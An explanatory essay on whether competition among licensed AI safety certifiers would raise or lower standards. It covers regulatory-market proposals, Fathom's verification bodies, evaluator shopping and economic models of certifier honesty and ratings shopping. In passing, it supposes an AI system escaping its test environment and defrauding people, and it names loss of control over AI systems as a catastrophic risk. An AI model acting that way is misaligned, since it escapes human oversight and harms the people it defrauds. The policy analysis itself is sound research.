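# Would letting AI developers choose among competing safety certifiers raise or lower standards?

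## What it would mean for AI developers to choose their safety certifier

A certifier is a body, usually private, that checks a product or a company against a standard and issues a certificate, a rating or an audit opinion. Accountants do this for company accounts, rating agencies for bonds, and inspection firms for ships and medical devices. Some American lawmakers want to extend the arrangement to advanced artificial intelligence. A government would license several certifiers, usually called independent verification organizations (IVOs), and a developer would have one of them check its systems. The FRONTIER Act in Congress and a failed California bill follow this pattern, Connecticut has enacted a pilot, and Virginia has ordered a study. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, developers under these frameworks would typically select and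 pay their own certifier, an arrangement known as the client-pays model. Supporters and critics disagree about whether competing for that business would make certifiers stricter or more lenient.

Suppose a developer has finished a new model, and the state has licensed three certifiers. Certifier A wants ten weeks, a copy of the model with its safeguards switched off, and interviews with staff. Certifier B wants four weeks and runs automated attacks through the interface that customers use. Certifier C wants two weeks and mostly reviews the developer's own test results. With a certificate from any of the three, if somebody uses the model to do harm and the victim sues, the court will presume that the developer took reasonable care. A rival is launching in a month, so the developer has an obvious reason to drop A. If it hires B, nobody can tell from the certificate whether B has tools that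 find in four weeks what A finds in ten, or simply finds less.

### Three kinds of choice and three meanings of "standards"

The developer in this example may be choosing more than a certifier. If the government has written one detailed test procedure that A, B and C all apply, the developer chooses only the certifier. If each certifier sets its own technical requirements, the developer also chooses a written standard. And if certification is voluntary, or a certificate from a neighbouring state counts equally, the developer also chooses a legal regime, the body of law under which courts and officials will judge its conduct.

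In other parts of the economy, companies often choose a legal regime, a written standard and a certifier separately. An American company chooses a legal regime when it incorporates in Delaware rather than Texas. In countries that allow it, a company chooses a written standard when it keeps its books under international rather than national accounting rules. It chooses a certifier when it hires an auditor. Some of these choices are much easier to reverse than others. A company can replace its auditor from one year to the next. Moving to another state's corporate law usually takes a shareholder vote and changes the rules on many matters at once, so few companies would do it to gain one lenient provision. Findings about one kind of choice therefore may not hold for another.

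The word "standards" is also ambiguous. It can refer to what the rules require, how strictly a certifier applies them, or how safe the resulting systems are. A rule might require that a model refuse to help anyone build a biological weapon. One certifier might test this by typing in twenty dangerous requests, another by paying specialists to spend a month trying to trick the model, and the model might be safe or unsafe in either case. Most evidence bears on only one of these meanings. A high pass rate, for instance, could mean that a certifier is lenient or that its clients are all careful. Stricter checking may also fail to make the systems in use safer if certification is voluntary and the least careful developers respond by opting out.

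### Regulatory markets

Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield first proposed competing private regulators for AI in a December 2019 preprint. Clark was then policy director at OpenAI and later co-founded Anthropic, and Hadfield is a legal scholar and economist now at Johns Hopkins University. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026), the latest version, begins with two shortcomings of existing regulation. Legislatures and agencies cannot turn a broad demand such as "safe AI" into technical requirements fast enough. Industry bodies can, but they then settle questions of value, such as how much risk to accept for how much innovation, and voters cannot hold them to account.

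They propose that government set the outcomes it wants, either as numbers (such as an accident rate for self-driving cars) or as principles, and license private regulators that can show their methods achieve them. In this arrangement, called a regulatory market, companies must buy oversight from a licensed regulator, but they may choose which one and may switch. Each regulator devises its own methods, so choosing a regulator also means choosing a written standard. In one of the paper's examples, seven regulators check facial recognition systems for unequal treatment of demographic groups. Three audit the training data, three run statistical tests on the system in operation, and one convenes jury-like panels of people.

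Hadfield and Clark illustrate the scheme with "red-teaming" for biological weapons risks. Red-teaming is the practice of attacking a model to find its weaknesses. Government would announce a date by which every developer of a frontier model must have a contract with a licensed red-teaming company. A group of experts would license these companies under the general principle that their work must justify high confidence that attackers cannot use the model to become more capable of producing dangerous toxins. The experts would decide what counts as high confidence, re-examine the licensees fairly often at first, and add more specific requirements or numerical measures over time.

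Hadfield and Clark hold that competing regulators would compete on cost and efficiency and not on quality, because a regulator that fails to achieve the outcomes the government sets would lose its licence. Those outcomes would be a minimum standard for every competitor. This is plausible for self-driving cars, since officials can count crashes and trace them to the regulator responsible. It is much harder for biological weapons, where success means that no attack happens, because years may pass without an attack even under a careless regulator. Where officials cannot measure the outcome, they cannot hold regulators to the minimum standard, and a regulator can cut its price by doing less.

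The paper warns that private regulators might work with their clients to cheat on government goals, citing the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis and the US aviation regulator's weak oversight of Boeing before the 737 MAX crashes. As safeguards, it proposes government audits of results, the power to suspend or revoke licences, rules that make switching easy, and possibly a cap on any one regulator's market share. It adds that rival regulators would have a motive to expose each other's cheating, and that officials might need to watch five or ten regulators instead of a thousand companies. The paper concedes that none of this works if government lacks the money, expertise or will to act.

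They also concede that competition is hard to sustain when only two or three companies build a given type of AI. Frontier AI is close to that situation, and a cap on market share could worsen part of the problem by making regulators more dependent on each client. With six developers of equal size and a cap of one third, a regulator could have at most two clients and would lose half its income if one left. Such a regulator would lack monopoly power but have a strong financial reason to avoid displeasing either client.

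### Ball's opt-in version

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, policy researcher Dean Ball (2025), who draws heavily on Hadfield and Clark, proposes a voluntary scheme that rewards developers for taking part. A government commission would license private bodies, each of which would publish its own safety and security standards, certify developers against them and audit those developers once a year. Certified developers would be protected from tort liability, the law under which injured people sue for compensation, when a customer's misuse of the model caused the harm. They would lose this protection if they were reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. It would never cover harm from a developer's own use of a model, such as a system that escapes from its test environment and defrauds people. Ball also suggests weaker variants, including one that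 ends full protection when property damage passes $500 million.

This design gives developers all three kinds of choice. They first decide whether to opt in. Ball welcomes that choice because firms would compare the new system with ordinary liability, and their decisions would be a market test of the two. Those that opt in then select a certifier and, with it, a written standard. Ball wants several certifiers so that they can experiment with different methods and serve different niches, such as models whose weights anyone can download. He also argues that competition would check regulation's tendency to grow more complex and costly over time. Competition is therefore meant to reduce the burden of certification somewhat, and the difficulty is to do this without making certification less strict.

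Ball proposes collective punishment to discourage a race to the bottom. If a certifier has been negligent, the commission can revoke its licence, and every developer it certified loses the safe harbour, including those that did nothing wrong. Two developers that share a lenient certifier each stand to lose from the other's accident, so both have a reason to choose a different one. Ball calls this a blunt instrument and would reserve it for serious misconduct. He also considers independence rules, such as requiring certifiers' staff to sell their holdings in AI companies and barring recent industry employees from certifiers' boards.

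The threat of revocation gives developers a stake in their certifier's reputation with the commission, which ordinary client-pays arrangements lack. But a developer that learns its certifier is lax has good reason to leave quietly and little reason to report it, since a report could end the developer's own protection before it has moved. Revocation also becomes harder to use as a certifier grows, because many officials would avoid stripping half the industry of legal protection in one day. A small certifier is easier to close but depends more on each client, which is also a drawback of Hadfield and Clark's cap on market share. And in Ball's own illustration, the commission acts after a poorly overseen model has caused a major harm.

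### Fathom's independent verification organizations

Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes model legislation for AI oversight, brought these ideas to state legislatures. It first called the certifiers multistakeholder regulatory organizations. Freedman's *How Fathom's Research Led Us to Propose Multistakeholder Regulatory Organizations* gives two reasons for tying them to tort law: every state has it, so one state's definition of reasonable care can influence the others, and it already deals with physical injury and property damage. In the current version, a government sets safety outcomes, licensed IVOs turn them into technical criteria, and developers volunteer for verification. Fathom's *Independent Oversight Marketplace for AI* describes the basic reward as a seal of approval, to which a state may add legal protection. States would also recognise each other's outcomes and standards, which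 would spare developers from following different rules in each state but would also let them look for the state with the most lenient licensing office.

Fathom's main safeguard is to have different parties build the AI, test it and set the safety outcomes. Hadfield and Freedman, in *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance*, add three grounds on which government could revoke an IVO's licence: its plan for verification proves misleading, it loses its independence, or new technology makes its methods obsolete. Under the third, even an honest IVO could lose its licence for failing to update its methods. For the legal benefit, they point to an Ohio bill under which verification earns a developer a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care. A victim could still win by showing that the developer had been careless, so the certificate would protect developers less than Ball's safe harbour,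 and a bad certificate would do less damage.

By June 2026 Fathom, the leading advocate of the IVO model, had narrowed its claim for competition. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* argues that verification should be compulsory for catastrophic risks, such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control over AI systems, and voluntary for harm to people and property. Fathom still wants a growing number of IVOs for both, but acknowledges that a competitive marketplace suits voluntary verification better.

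### The two predictions

Fathom makes the strongest version of the optimistic prediction. Its *Designing Trustworthy Public-Private Verification Frameworks for AI Governance*, a summary of a workshop it held in February 2026, asserts that competition among IVOs drives a race to the top in testing. The workshop's panelists said that typical tests give a model only a handful of prompts, while real failures can emerge over conversations of several hundred turns. A private certifier that learned to test such conversations cheaply could sell the method to many developers, who would get a better check in less time. It could also attract investors and engineers whom a government agency cannot.

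Competition among certifiers will produce better safety checks only if somebody wants them. A test that finds more faults benefits the public, but a developer in a hurry may prefer a less thorough one. Advocates answer that corporate customers, insurers and government purchasers will prefer systems with a credible certificate, so developers will seek out certifiers known for rigour. In an interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Private Governance*, Andrew Freedman of Fathom also argues that companies hand detailed government rules to a compliance department, which does the minimum, whereas a goal set by respected experts gives them something to strive for.

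The pessimistic prediction is that the same market would lower standards. Nathan Labenz, who conducted that interview and likes the proposal, asked how to stop companies from choosing the most permissive certifier. Anthropic (2026), itself a developer that would have to hire evaluators, warns in its *Advanced AI Framework* of "evaluator shopping", in which companies look for the least demanding evaluator. The broader term "certifier shopping" also covers hiring several certifiers and publishing only the most favourable result. This can lower strictness even without bribery, because safety testing involves many judgement calls, and a certifier that settles every doubtful one against its clients may lose some of them. Anthropic suggests that government agencies rate evaluators and assign the best of them to developers at random, which would remove the developers' choice. It also opposes any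 safe harbour or legal presumption for developers that comply. Tech Policy Press foresees a similar problem in auditor training, with competing programmes for AI auditors cutting the quality of their courses and credentials in pursuit of profit.

The two sides partly agree. Hadfield and Clark accept that regulators will be tempted to skimp on oversight, and the Institute for Law & AI objects more to who selects and pays the certifier than to private oversight itself. Its alternative, compulsory liability insurance, is also private. The two sides disagree mostly on the factual question of whether licensing, reputation and the threat of revocation outweigh a developer's power to switch certifiers.

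### Which comparisons are apt

There is not yet enough evidence from AI to settle that question. Fathom reports that workshop panelists said the market for independent assurance had not materialised at scale. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Can a market-based regulatory framework help govern AI?* reports that participants in another workshop concluded that governments still need clearer goals and more technical expertise to oversee private regulators, and that licensing systems and insurance mechanisms need further development. Other industries have let clients choose who checks them for decades, and researchers have studied the results. Those industries differ from AI, and from one another, in ways that affect how much their experience applies to AI.

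AI safety certification differs from financial auditing partly in who bears the harm. Investors lose money when an auditor misses a fraud, and they can refuse to fund companies with dubious auditors, so a company that needs capital has some reason to hire a strict one. But an AI model can also harm people who are not its developer's investors or customers and have no say in the choice of certifier. A hospital crippled by an attack that criminals planned with an AI model, for example, may never have dealt with the model's developer. Liability is the usual way to make a company pay for such losses, but Ball's safe harbour removes it in cases like this one, where a customer misuses the model. Evidence from fields where bystanders are harmed is therefore more relevant to the catastrophic risks of AI than evidence from financial markets.

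Fields also differ in how soon a certifier's mistakes come to light. If a certifier passes a car with bad brakes, an accident may follow within months, and somebody may trace it back to the certifier. A certifier that overlooks a model's usefulness to bioterrorists might collect fees for many years before anything happens, and its stricter competitors could be out of business by then. More ordinary AI failures, such as harmful advice to users, come to light much sooner. Experience from fields with quick feedback is therefore a fair guide to how certifiers would handle ordinary failures, but a poor guide to how they would handle rare disasters.

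The developer can also watch the certifier at work, while customers, courts and the public generally see only the certificate. A commentary in Fortune (2026) notes that insurers have no trusted third-party basis for evaluating catastrophic AI risks, although they are among the buyers that optimists count on to reward rigour. Re-checking, in which government or another independent body inspects something already certified, can expose a lax certifier, and fields differ widely in how much of it they do. Even then, a reputation for rigour helps a certifier only if somebody treats its certificates differently. In the example of the three certifiers, the court does not, because it applies the same presumption of reasonable care whether A or C signed.

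## Economic models of competing certifiers

Economists have modelled markets for certificates since the 1990s, usually with credit ratings, audits or product labels in mind. In some models, rival certifiers tell buyers more than a single certifier would, while in others competition makes certificates less reliable. Most of the models assume that a seller knows how good its product is, buyers do not, and a certifier can find out for a fee. The results differ because of each model's further assumptions, such as whether the certifier can lie, whether buyers see through a lenient certificate, and when anyone learns the product's true quality.

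### When rivals reveal more than a monopolist

*Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (Lizzeri, 1999) gives the result most favourable to competition, which is that it can lead certifiers to reveal everything they learn about quality. In the model, certifiers inspect sellers and then choose how much to tell buyers. In a class of markets, a monopolist certifier earns most by revealing only whether quality is above some minimal standard, and it still captures a large share of the gains from trade.

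Suppose, for example, that products are worth anything from 0 to 100 to buyers, with every value equally likely, and that inspection costs nothing. The monopolist passes every product. Buyers assume that a product without a certificate is worthless, so every seller needs one. A certified product sells for the average value, 50, and the monopolist can charge each seller almost that much. If it published exact values instead, its best fee would be 25, only the half of sellers with the better products would pay, and its income would fall from nearly 50 per seller to 12.5.

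A rival can break up this arrangement. The owner of a product worth 90 is paying almost 50 for a certificate that lets it sell at 50. If another certifier offers to publish exact values for a fee of 10, that owner switches, sells at 90 and keeps 80. Once the owners of the best products have left, the average value of the products the monopolist certifies falls, so the owners of the next best leave too, and so on down the scale.

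This works because certifiers in the model can stay silent but cannot lie, and because every above-average seller gains when buyers learn its exact quality. The second condition is doubtful for AI. If a certificate gives a developer a presumption of reasonable care in court, a developer that barely passes gets the same presumption as one that passes easily. A certifier that offers a more detailed report can then sell it only to developers whose customers care about the detail.

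Competition may also lead certifiers to set different standards, rather than making them all stricter or all laxer. *Competition in Certification Markets* (Fazeli, 2019) presents a model of credit ratings in which certifiers compete on strictness as well as fees. The leader sets a high standard and the follower sets the minimum. Buyers can then infer something about a seller's quality from its choice of certifier. This helps buyers who know which certifier is stricter, but not bystanders harmed by a product that met only the minimum.

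### Why an honest certifier needs high fees

If certifiers can lie, their fees also affect their honesty, because a certifier with no future income to lose will take a bribe. Strausz (2004), in *Honest Certification and the Threat of Capture*, asks when the fear of losing future business is enough to keep a certifier honest. In the model, a new seller arrives each period and can either pay the ordinary fee for an honest inspection or accept the certifier's secret offer to certify its product at the highest quality in return for a bribe. Buyers discover the true quality after using the product, and they never trust a certifier again after one false certificate.

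Let quality run from 0 to 1, with a fee *p* and an inspection cost *c*. Let δ be the value today of a dollar that the certifier will earn next period, and λ the part of a bribe that is of use to the certifier (a bribe paid in favours is worth less than cash). The certifier stays honest if

δ/(1 − δ) × (1 − 2*p*)(*p* − *c*) ≥ λ(1 − *p*).

The left side is the value of all future profits from honest certification, where a fraction 1 − 2*p* of sellers buy a certificate and each brings in *p* − *c*. The right side is the largest bribe a bad seller would pay.

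In the example above, with its scale of 0 to 100, a fee of 25 earns the certifier an average of 12.5 per period. Uncertified products sell for 25, so the owner of a worthless product would pay up to 75 to have it sold at 100. A certifier that can take cash bribes will refuse only if a dollar next period is worth at least 86 cents to it today. If two certifiers split the business equally, each has half as much future profit to lose but is offered the same bribe, so the threshold rises to 92 cents.

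In Strausz's model, price competition between certifiers leads to an honest monopoly rather than to corruption. Buyers can see the fees, and they know that below a certain fee a certifier makes more money by being dishonest. Certifiers therefore undercut each other only until they reach the lowest fee at which a certifier with the whole market would stay honest, and at that fee there is room for only one. If a government wanted several certifiers and limited the market share of each, as Hadfield and Clark suggest, Strausz's reasoning implies that it would have to accept either higher fees or a stronger temptation for certifiers to be dishonest.

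Strausz uses the same logic to identify a drawback of independence rules. After the collapse of the energy company Enron, whose auditor Arthur Andersen had allegedly obtained lucrative side contracts in exchange for lenient audits, Congress made auditors separate accounting from consulting. Strausz points out that this also reduces the future income an honest auditor stands to lose. The point is valid within the model, but side contracts are also a convenient way to pay a bribe, and the model does not show which effect is larger in practice.

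Strausz assumes that buyers learn the truth after every sale, and of the model's assumptions this one fits AI least well. If only one false certificate in ten were ever discovered, the certifier would expect to lose a tenth as much by cheating, and the 86 cents in the single-certifier example would rise to 98. If only rare disasters exposed false certificates, a certifier might have to care about income decades away to stay honest.

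In other models, reputation can fail to keep a certifier honest even without competition. Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet (2009) study a single rating agency. *The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) summarises their finding that the agency may rate accurately until investors trust it and then collect fees for inflated ratings, in repeated cycles. The temptation to inflate grows with the share of the agency's business that comes from complex products. A certifier that examined only frontier AI models would therefore face the strongest temptation, and a large inspection company with many other lines of work would face less.

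*Intermediaries Revisited* reaches a related conclusion about mature markets, where switching costs and the difficulty of judging a certifier's work protect a few established firms. This protection gives them profits worth defending and also lets them save money by occasionally reducing accuracy.

A certifier also has a reputation with its clients, who may want the opposite of what the public wants. In *Two-sided reputation in certification markets*, Bouvard and Levy (2013) show that a monopoly certifier's profit first rises and then falls as it becomes known for accuracy. Greater accuracy attracts sellers of good products but can drive away sellers of bad ones, who also pay fees. Past some point the certifier earns more by being a little less accurate, so concern for its reputation leads it to lower its accuracy. Careless AI developers might likewise avoid rigorous certifiers, and a certifier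 with only a few potential clients could hardly ignore losing them.

### Shopping among honest certifiers

Standards can fall even if every certifier tells the truth. Skreta and Veldkamp (2009) assume that rating agencies are honest but their measurements contain some error, and that the seller decides which ratings to publish. Suppose each certifier mistakenly passes an unsafe product 20% of the time, and these mistakes are independent. A developer with an unsafe product then has a 36% chance of at least one pass from two certifiers, and a 67% chance from five. The more error the measurements contain, the more a seller gains by shopping among certifiers, and current tests of AI models leave a lot of room for error. The seller also needs an audience that does not ask about the ratings it did not publish, and Skreta and Veldkamp assume that some investors are naive in this way.

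Bolton and colleagues add the possibility that a rating agency lies. In their model, an investment is good or bad with equal probability. The agency receives an imperfect private signal of the investment's quality, proposes a rating, and collects its fee only if the client publishes that rating. Some investors understand the agency's motives, while "trusting" investors take a published rating at face value. If the agency gives a good rating despite a bad signal and the investment defaults, investors work out that the agency lied and ignore its later ratings. The agency therefore inflates its ratings whenever the fee is larger than the future profit it would lose if caught, multiplied by the chance of being caught.

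A second agency has mixed effects on this calculation. Each agency can charge less for an inflated rating than a monopolist could, because a second good rating adds less than a first, but each also has less future business to lose. The clearest harm from competition comes through ratings shopping, even when both agencies are honest. If one has a good signal and the other a bad one, the two cancel out and the investment is again as likely to be bad as good. The client publishes only the good rating, so trusting investors buy too much. Bolton and colleagues find that two agencies often produce a worse outcome than a monopoly, even though two honest opinions contain more information than one. In a two-period version of the model, two agencies always produce a worse outcome.

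The trusting investors matter most for AI. Bolton and colleagues suggest that even sensible investors may be trusting, such as fund managers whose pay hardly depends on the result or who are required by regulation to buy only highly rated investments. A court is in the same position if it must presume that a developer took reasonable care whichever certifier signed. Giving every certificate the same legal benefit therefore creates the kind of audience that makes it profitable to shop for a favorable certifier.

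The model also predicts more inflation when failures are rare and when a client is large or returns repeatedly. All of these conditions are present in frontier AI, where a few developers would need a certificate for each new AI system.

Camanho, Deb and Liu (2010), in *Credit Rating and Competition*, likewise find that agencies inflate ratings more under competition than under monopoly. Wang and Xu (2015) show that competition makes inflation worse when issuers pay for ratings, but reduces it when agencies can also publish ratings that nobody ordered. They also show that every agency reports truthfully when a third party pays. An AI certifier could publish unsolicited tests of a model that is already on sale, but it would need the developer's permission to test an unreleased model or a version with the safeguards switched off.

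There is an argument for having the client pay. Stahl and Strausz (2017) compare certificates paid for by sellers with certificates paid for by buyers, and find that seller-paid certificates make a market more transparent. A seller's decision to seek certification is informative because a seller with something to hide is less likely to ask for an inspection. This would apply to a voluntary scheme such as Ball's if customers noticed which developers had stayed out. Under a compulsory scheme, every developer must have a certificate, so having one does not show customers how confident a developer is in its own product.

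Bolton and colleagues also test remedies. If the client must pay before it learns the rating, the agency has no reason to inflate it, but the client can still hide a bad result unless every rating must be published. Upfront payment may also make the agency lazy, since it earns the same fee for poor work. Bolton and colleagues therefore think someone might have to supervise its methods.

### Which developers would choose a strict certifier

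Josh Lerner and Jean Tirole asked in *A Model of Forum Shopping* (2006) who would choose a tough certifier. Their answer is the applicants with the weaker case. Imagine that customers will buy a model only if they are at least 90% confident that it is safe. They start out 88% confident in an established developer and 50% confident in a newcomer. Both certifiers on offer pass every safe model, but the lenient one also passes half of the unsafe models, and the strict one only 5%. A lenient pass raises confidence in the established developer to 94%, which is enough. It raises confidence in the newcomer only to 67%, while a strict pass would raise it to 95%. The newcomer has to take the hard test, and the established developer can take the easy one. (The numbers are illustrative.)

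In this model, the applicant needs to persuade a sceptical audience that knows how tough each certifier is. Both assumptions favour the view that competition raises standards. But the developers with the best reputations may still choose the weakest checks, and in AI these developers often have the most capable models. Bolton and colleagues describe a later paper by Farhi, Lerner and Tirole in which sellers may try the strict certifier first and move to an easier one if they fail. If customers cannot see the failed applications, a strict certifier could have many applicants without keeping unsafe products off the market.

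The legal benefit of a certificate and its value to customers can be put into one illustrative calculation. A lenient certificate is worth only its legal benefit, *L*. A strict one is worth *L* plus a market premium, *M*, which covers whatever customers, insurers and investors will pay for the extra rigour. The developer has a probability *q*_S = 0.8 of passing the strict check and *q*_L = 1 of passing the lenient one. Complying with the strict certifier's demands costs *C*_S = 60, and with the lenient one's, *C*_L = 10. The developer expects to gain *q*_S(*L* + *M*) − *C*_S from the strict certifier and *q*_L*L* − *C*_L from the lenient one. It therefore chooses the strict one only if

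*M* > [(*C*_S − *C*_L) + (*q*_L − *q*_S)*L*] / *q*_S.

The premium must be more than 75 if *L* is 50, and more than 112.5 if *L* is 200. A larger legal reward makes the strict certifier less attractive because the developer has more to lose by failing. *L* makes no difference to a developer that is sure to pass both checks, which needs a premium of 50 to cover the extra cost.

Re-checking can reverse this. Suppose government inspectors re-examine certified developers and find that half of the lenient certificates are void, but none of the strict ones are.

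| Legal benefit *L* | Lenient certificates voided | Gain from strict certifier if *M* = 0 | Gain from lenient certifier | Premium *M* needed for strict to win |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | none | −20 | 40 | more than 75 |
| 200 | none | 100 | 190 | more than 112.5 |
| 50 | half | −20 | 15 | more than 43.75 |
| 200 | half | 100 | 90 | none |

With *L* at 200, the strict certifier now wins by 100 to 90 even if no customer cares about rigour. With *L* at 50 it still loses, because half of a small benefit is little to lose. A generous legal benefit therefore encourages leniency if nobody re-checks certificates, but discourages it if re-checking voids enough of the lenient ones. In this example, with *L* at 200, re-checking must void at least 45% of lenient certificates. If inspectors caught only one in five, the lenient certifier would stay well ahead.

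An older dispute about American corporate law also concerns the premium *M*. William Cary warned of a race to the bottom, and Ralph Winter answered that investors would punish companies for choosing bad law. Fathom hopes that competition will produce cheaper and better tests, which would lower *C*_S. If a strict certifier cut its clients' compliance costs from 60 to 10, the premium it needs at *L* = 200 would fall from 112.5 to 50. It would still need a premium because the developer could still fail.

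### Harm to outsiders and the certifier's own liability

In most of these models, the victims of a bad certificate are buyers, who can protect themselves next time. *Imperfect competition in certification markets* (Franzoni 1999) instead considers firms that need a certificate to operate and that harm outsiders if they ignore the safety rules. The firms cannot pay for the harm they do, but a certifier can, and it owes a penalty if an accident or a government inspection reveals that it passed a firm it should have failed. This setting is closer to AI's catastrophic risks than any model of credit ratings.

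Checking costs the certifier money, so it checks only if enough applicants are likely to be breaking the rules. Suppose a thorough check costs 10, the penalty for a wrong certificate is 1,000, and one in ten wrong certificates is discovered. A wrong certificate then costs the certifier 100 on average, so checking is worthwhile only if more than 10% of applicants are breaking the rules. The share settles at 10%, however many certifiers there are, because certifiers check more when it is higher, which deters rule-breakers, and less when it is lower, which brings them back. Doubling the penalty cuts the share to 5%.

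Liability also makes certifier shopping much less profitable. Careless firms prefer the most lenient certifier, but as more of them become its clients, that certifier can expect more penalties and has to become stricter. In equilibrium, all certifiers check equally hard.

More certifiers means lower fees, so more firms apply, both careful and careless. Certifiers respond by catching a larger share of the careless ones, and the net effect on outsiders can go either way. In one plausible set of values for Franzoni's formulas, a firm's benefit from operating is half the highest compliance cost, a full check costs a tenth of the highest compliance cost, and the expected penalty equals the highest compliance cost. Out of every 10,000 potential entrants, the number of careless firms that get certified is then 133 with one certifier, 138 with two, 133 with three and 110 with ten. These differences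 are small compared with the effect of the penalty.

The model's weak point is the penalty, which a certifier may be unable to pay. If only one wrong certificate in a thousand is discovered, the penalty in the example must rise from 1,000 to 100,000 to have the same effect. A certifier cannot pay more than it owns, and a company that tests AI models may own little besides computers and the goodwill of its clients. If the expected penalty falls below the cost of a check, certifiers in this model do not check.

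### An evolutionary model of AI regulatory markets

*Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models the regulatory markets that Clark and Hadfield proposed. It extends an earlier model from *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019), in which two AI companies race towards a breakthrough. A company that skips safety work moves *s* times as fast, but runs a risk *p*_r of a disaster that wipes out its gains. If the prize is large and near, the two companies together are better off being careful whenever *p*_r is above 1 − 1/*s*. But a careful company that meets a careless rival loses the race and gets nothing, so companies settle on being careful only when *p*_r is above 1 − 1/(3*s*). If carelessness makes a company 1.5 times as fast, there is a "dilemma zone" between risks of 33% and 78%, in which companies will be careless although all of them would gain if none were.

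Bova and colleagues add a population of 50 private regulators to one of 50 companies. Each regulator first decides whether to invest in good methods. A high-quality regulator loses 1 per company before any government payment, and in the main scenario it detects carelessness 60% of the time. A low-quality one breaks even and detects nothing. Companies see the regulator's decision before they act, and they can be careful always, never, or only under a high-quality regulator. A company caught being careless must slow to half the speed of a careful one. It can still win, but under a high-quality regulator a careful company facing a careless rival takes the prize 40% of the time instead of never. Over time, regulators and companies copy whichever of their peers earn the most.

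The government can pay regulators in two ways. A "bounty" is a payment for catching a careless company. With a "vigilant" incentive, the government pays every regulator in advance and takes the payment back if it finds carelessness that the regulator missed. With a payment of 1.2 per company, regulators earn the following.

| Behaviour of companies | Bounty, high quality | Bounty, low quality | Vigilant, high quality | Vigilant, low quality |
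|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always careful | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always careless | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Careful only under a high-quality regulator | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

The last row shows why bounties fail. A good regulator frightens companies into behaving well, finds nothing, and earns no bounty to cover its costs. Regulators learn not to invest, and companies in the dilemma zone remain careless. A bigger bounty does not solve the problem. With a bounty above about 1.67, a regulator would profit from investing as long as companies stayed careless, but they would reform as soon as they saw a good regulator coming, and it would earn no bounties. Under the vigilant incentive, the good regulator keeps its payment because nothing went wrong, and the bad one loses it.

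Bova and colleagues warn that a reputation system can accidentally become a bounty if it gives the best ratings to regulators that report the most violations. This is a practical concern for Anthropic's suggestion that government agencies rate evaluators, because rating them by the number of faults they report would favor evaluators that exaggerate over those that make developers more careful and so have fewer faults to report.

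Even with vigilant incentives, some regulators grow complacent. Once companies are always careful, a regulator earns 1.2 by doing nothing and 0.2 by doing its job (first row of the table), so some stop doing it and carelessness returns. For this reason, a government agency with the same 60% detection rate reduces risk more than the regulatory market does, and it removes carelessness from the dilemma zone completely. Bova and colleagues still prefer the market on balance, because the agency also slows companies down in cases where society would gain from taking the risk. They add that excessive regulation matters much less if AI can do serious harm to outsiders. For catastrophic risks, then, their model gives competition little advantage over a competent agency, and the case for private regulators depends on their being better at detection.

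The model also does not let companies choose their regulator, which is the choice in dispute. Bova and colleagues describe private regulators as competing for clients, but their equations match each company to a regulator and do not allow it to switch. A regulator's income depends on the government's payment, not on how many companies prefer it. Because certifier shopping cannot occur in the model, the success of vigilant incentives there is not evidence that they would prevent it.

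In their discussion, Bova and colleagues expect companies to pay more to regulators that judge them favourably, though they note that some might pay for prestige instead. In the model, if low-quality regulators detect nothing, the vigilant payment must exceed the extra profit that a low-quality regulator makes over a high-quality one, which is 1 in the main scenario. If companies paid a lenient regulator 0.3 more than a strict one, that extra profit would rise to 1.3, and a payment of 1.2 would no longer be enough.

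The vigilant incentive also depends on the government always discovering what a low-quality regulator missed. Suppose it does so only with probability *d*. A low-quality regulator then keeps its payment *g* with probability 1 − *d*, so investing in quality is more profitable only if *g* − 1 is greater than (1 − *d*)*g*, which means *g* must be greater than 1/*d*. If the government finds half of the missed cases, the payment must be above 2, and if it finds a tenth, above 10. Bova and colleagues accept that regulatory markets need a government able to monitor AI companies independently. This calculation suggests that weak monitoring, besides being risky, raises the payment needed to make regulators invest in quality.

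More recent work on the economics of AI regulation has often addressed problems other than competition among certifiers. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) cites models of liability for catastrophes, rivalry between countries, and regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised trials with limited numbers of users. Its own model has one developer and one regulator. The developer is more optimistic about the dangers than society is, and the regulator cannot observe how optimistic. Taxing the developer for expected or actual harm does not lead it to test enough, because the right tax depends on beliefs the regulator cannot observe. Under the best policy in this model, the regulator decides whether an AI model needs a limited trial, then uses the results to decide whether to allow a full release.

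A private certifier could make both decisions instead of the regulator. But certifiers would honestly disagree about how dangerous a model is, and an optimistic developer would hire an optimistic certifier.

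## Experiments that changed who picks and pays the checker

In the Indian state of Gujarat, economists and the state's pollution regulator stopped about half of 473 factories from choosing their own auditors and let the rest continue to choose. The result is the most direct evidence on whether the client-pays model makes certifiers lenient. Since the early 2000s, laboratory experiments have tested related arrangements, including one in which investors hire the auditor and one in which sellers compete for customers who cannot judge the sellers' work.

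### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat ordered factories with a high potential for pollution to submit an environmental audit every year. Each plant hired and paid a private audit firm, which measured its pollution on visits of about a day in each of three seasons. The firm reported to the plant and to the regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes safeguards much like those now proposed for AI. An audit team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row. If the board found a firm's report inaccurate, it could decertify the firm and void its reports for other plants too, which is close to Ball's collective punishment.

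On paper this was strict, but hardly anybody checked the auditors' work. Plants and auditors told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees ($200 to $300). Plants under the old system paid 24,000 on average, while a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common type, cost about 40,000. At those prices many auditors cannot have been taking all the readings they reported. The board thought the reports were useless for enforcement and reviewed them mostly as a formality. The plants needed a report to avoid closure, and a cheap one worked as well as a careful one. Unlike the sellers in Strausz's model, they had no buyers who would distrust a cheap certificate.

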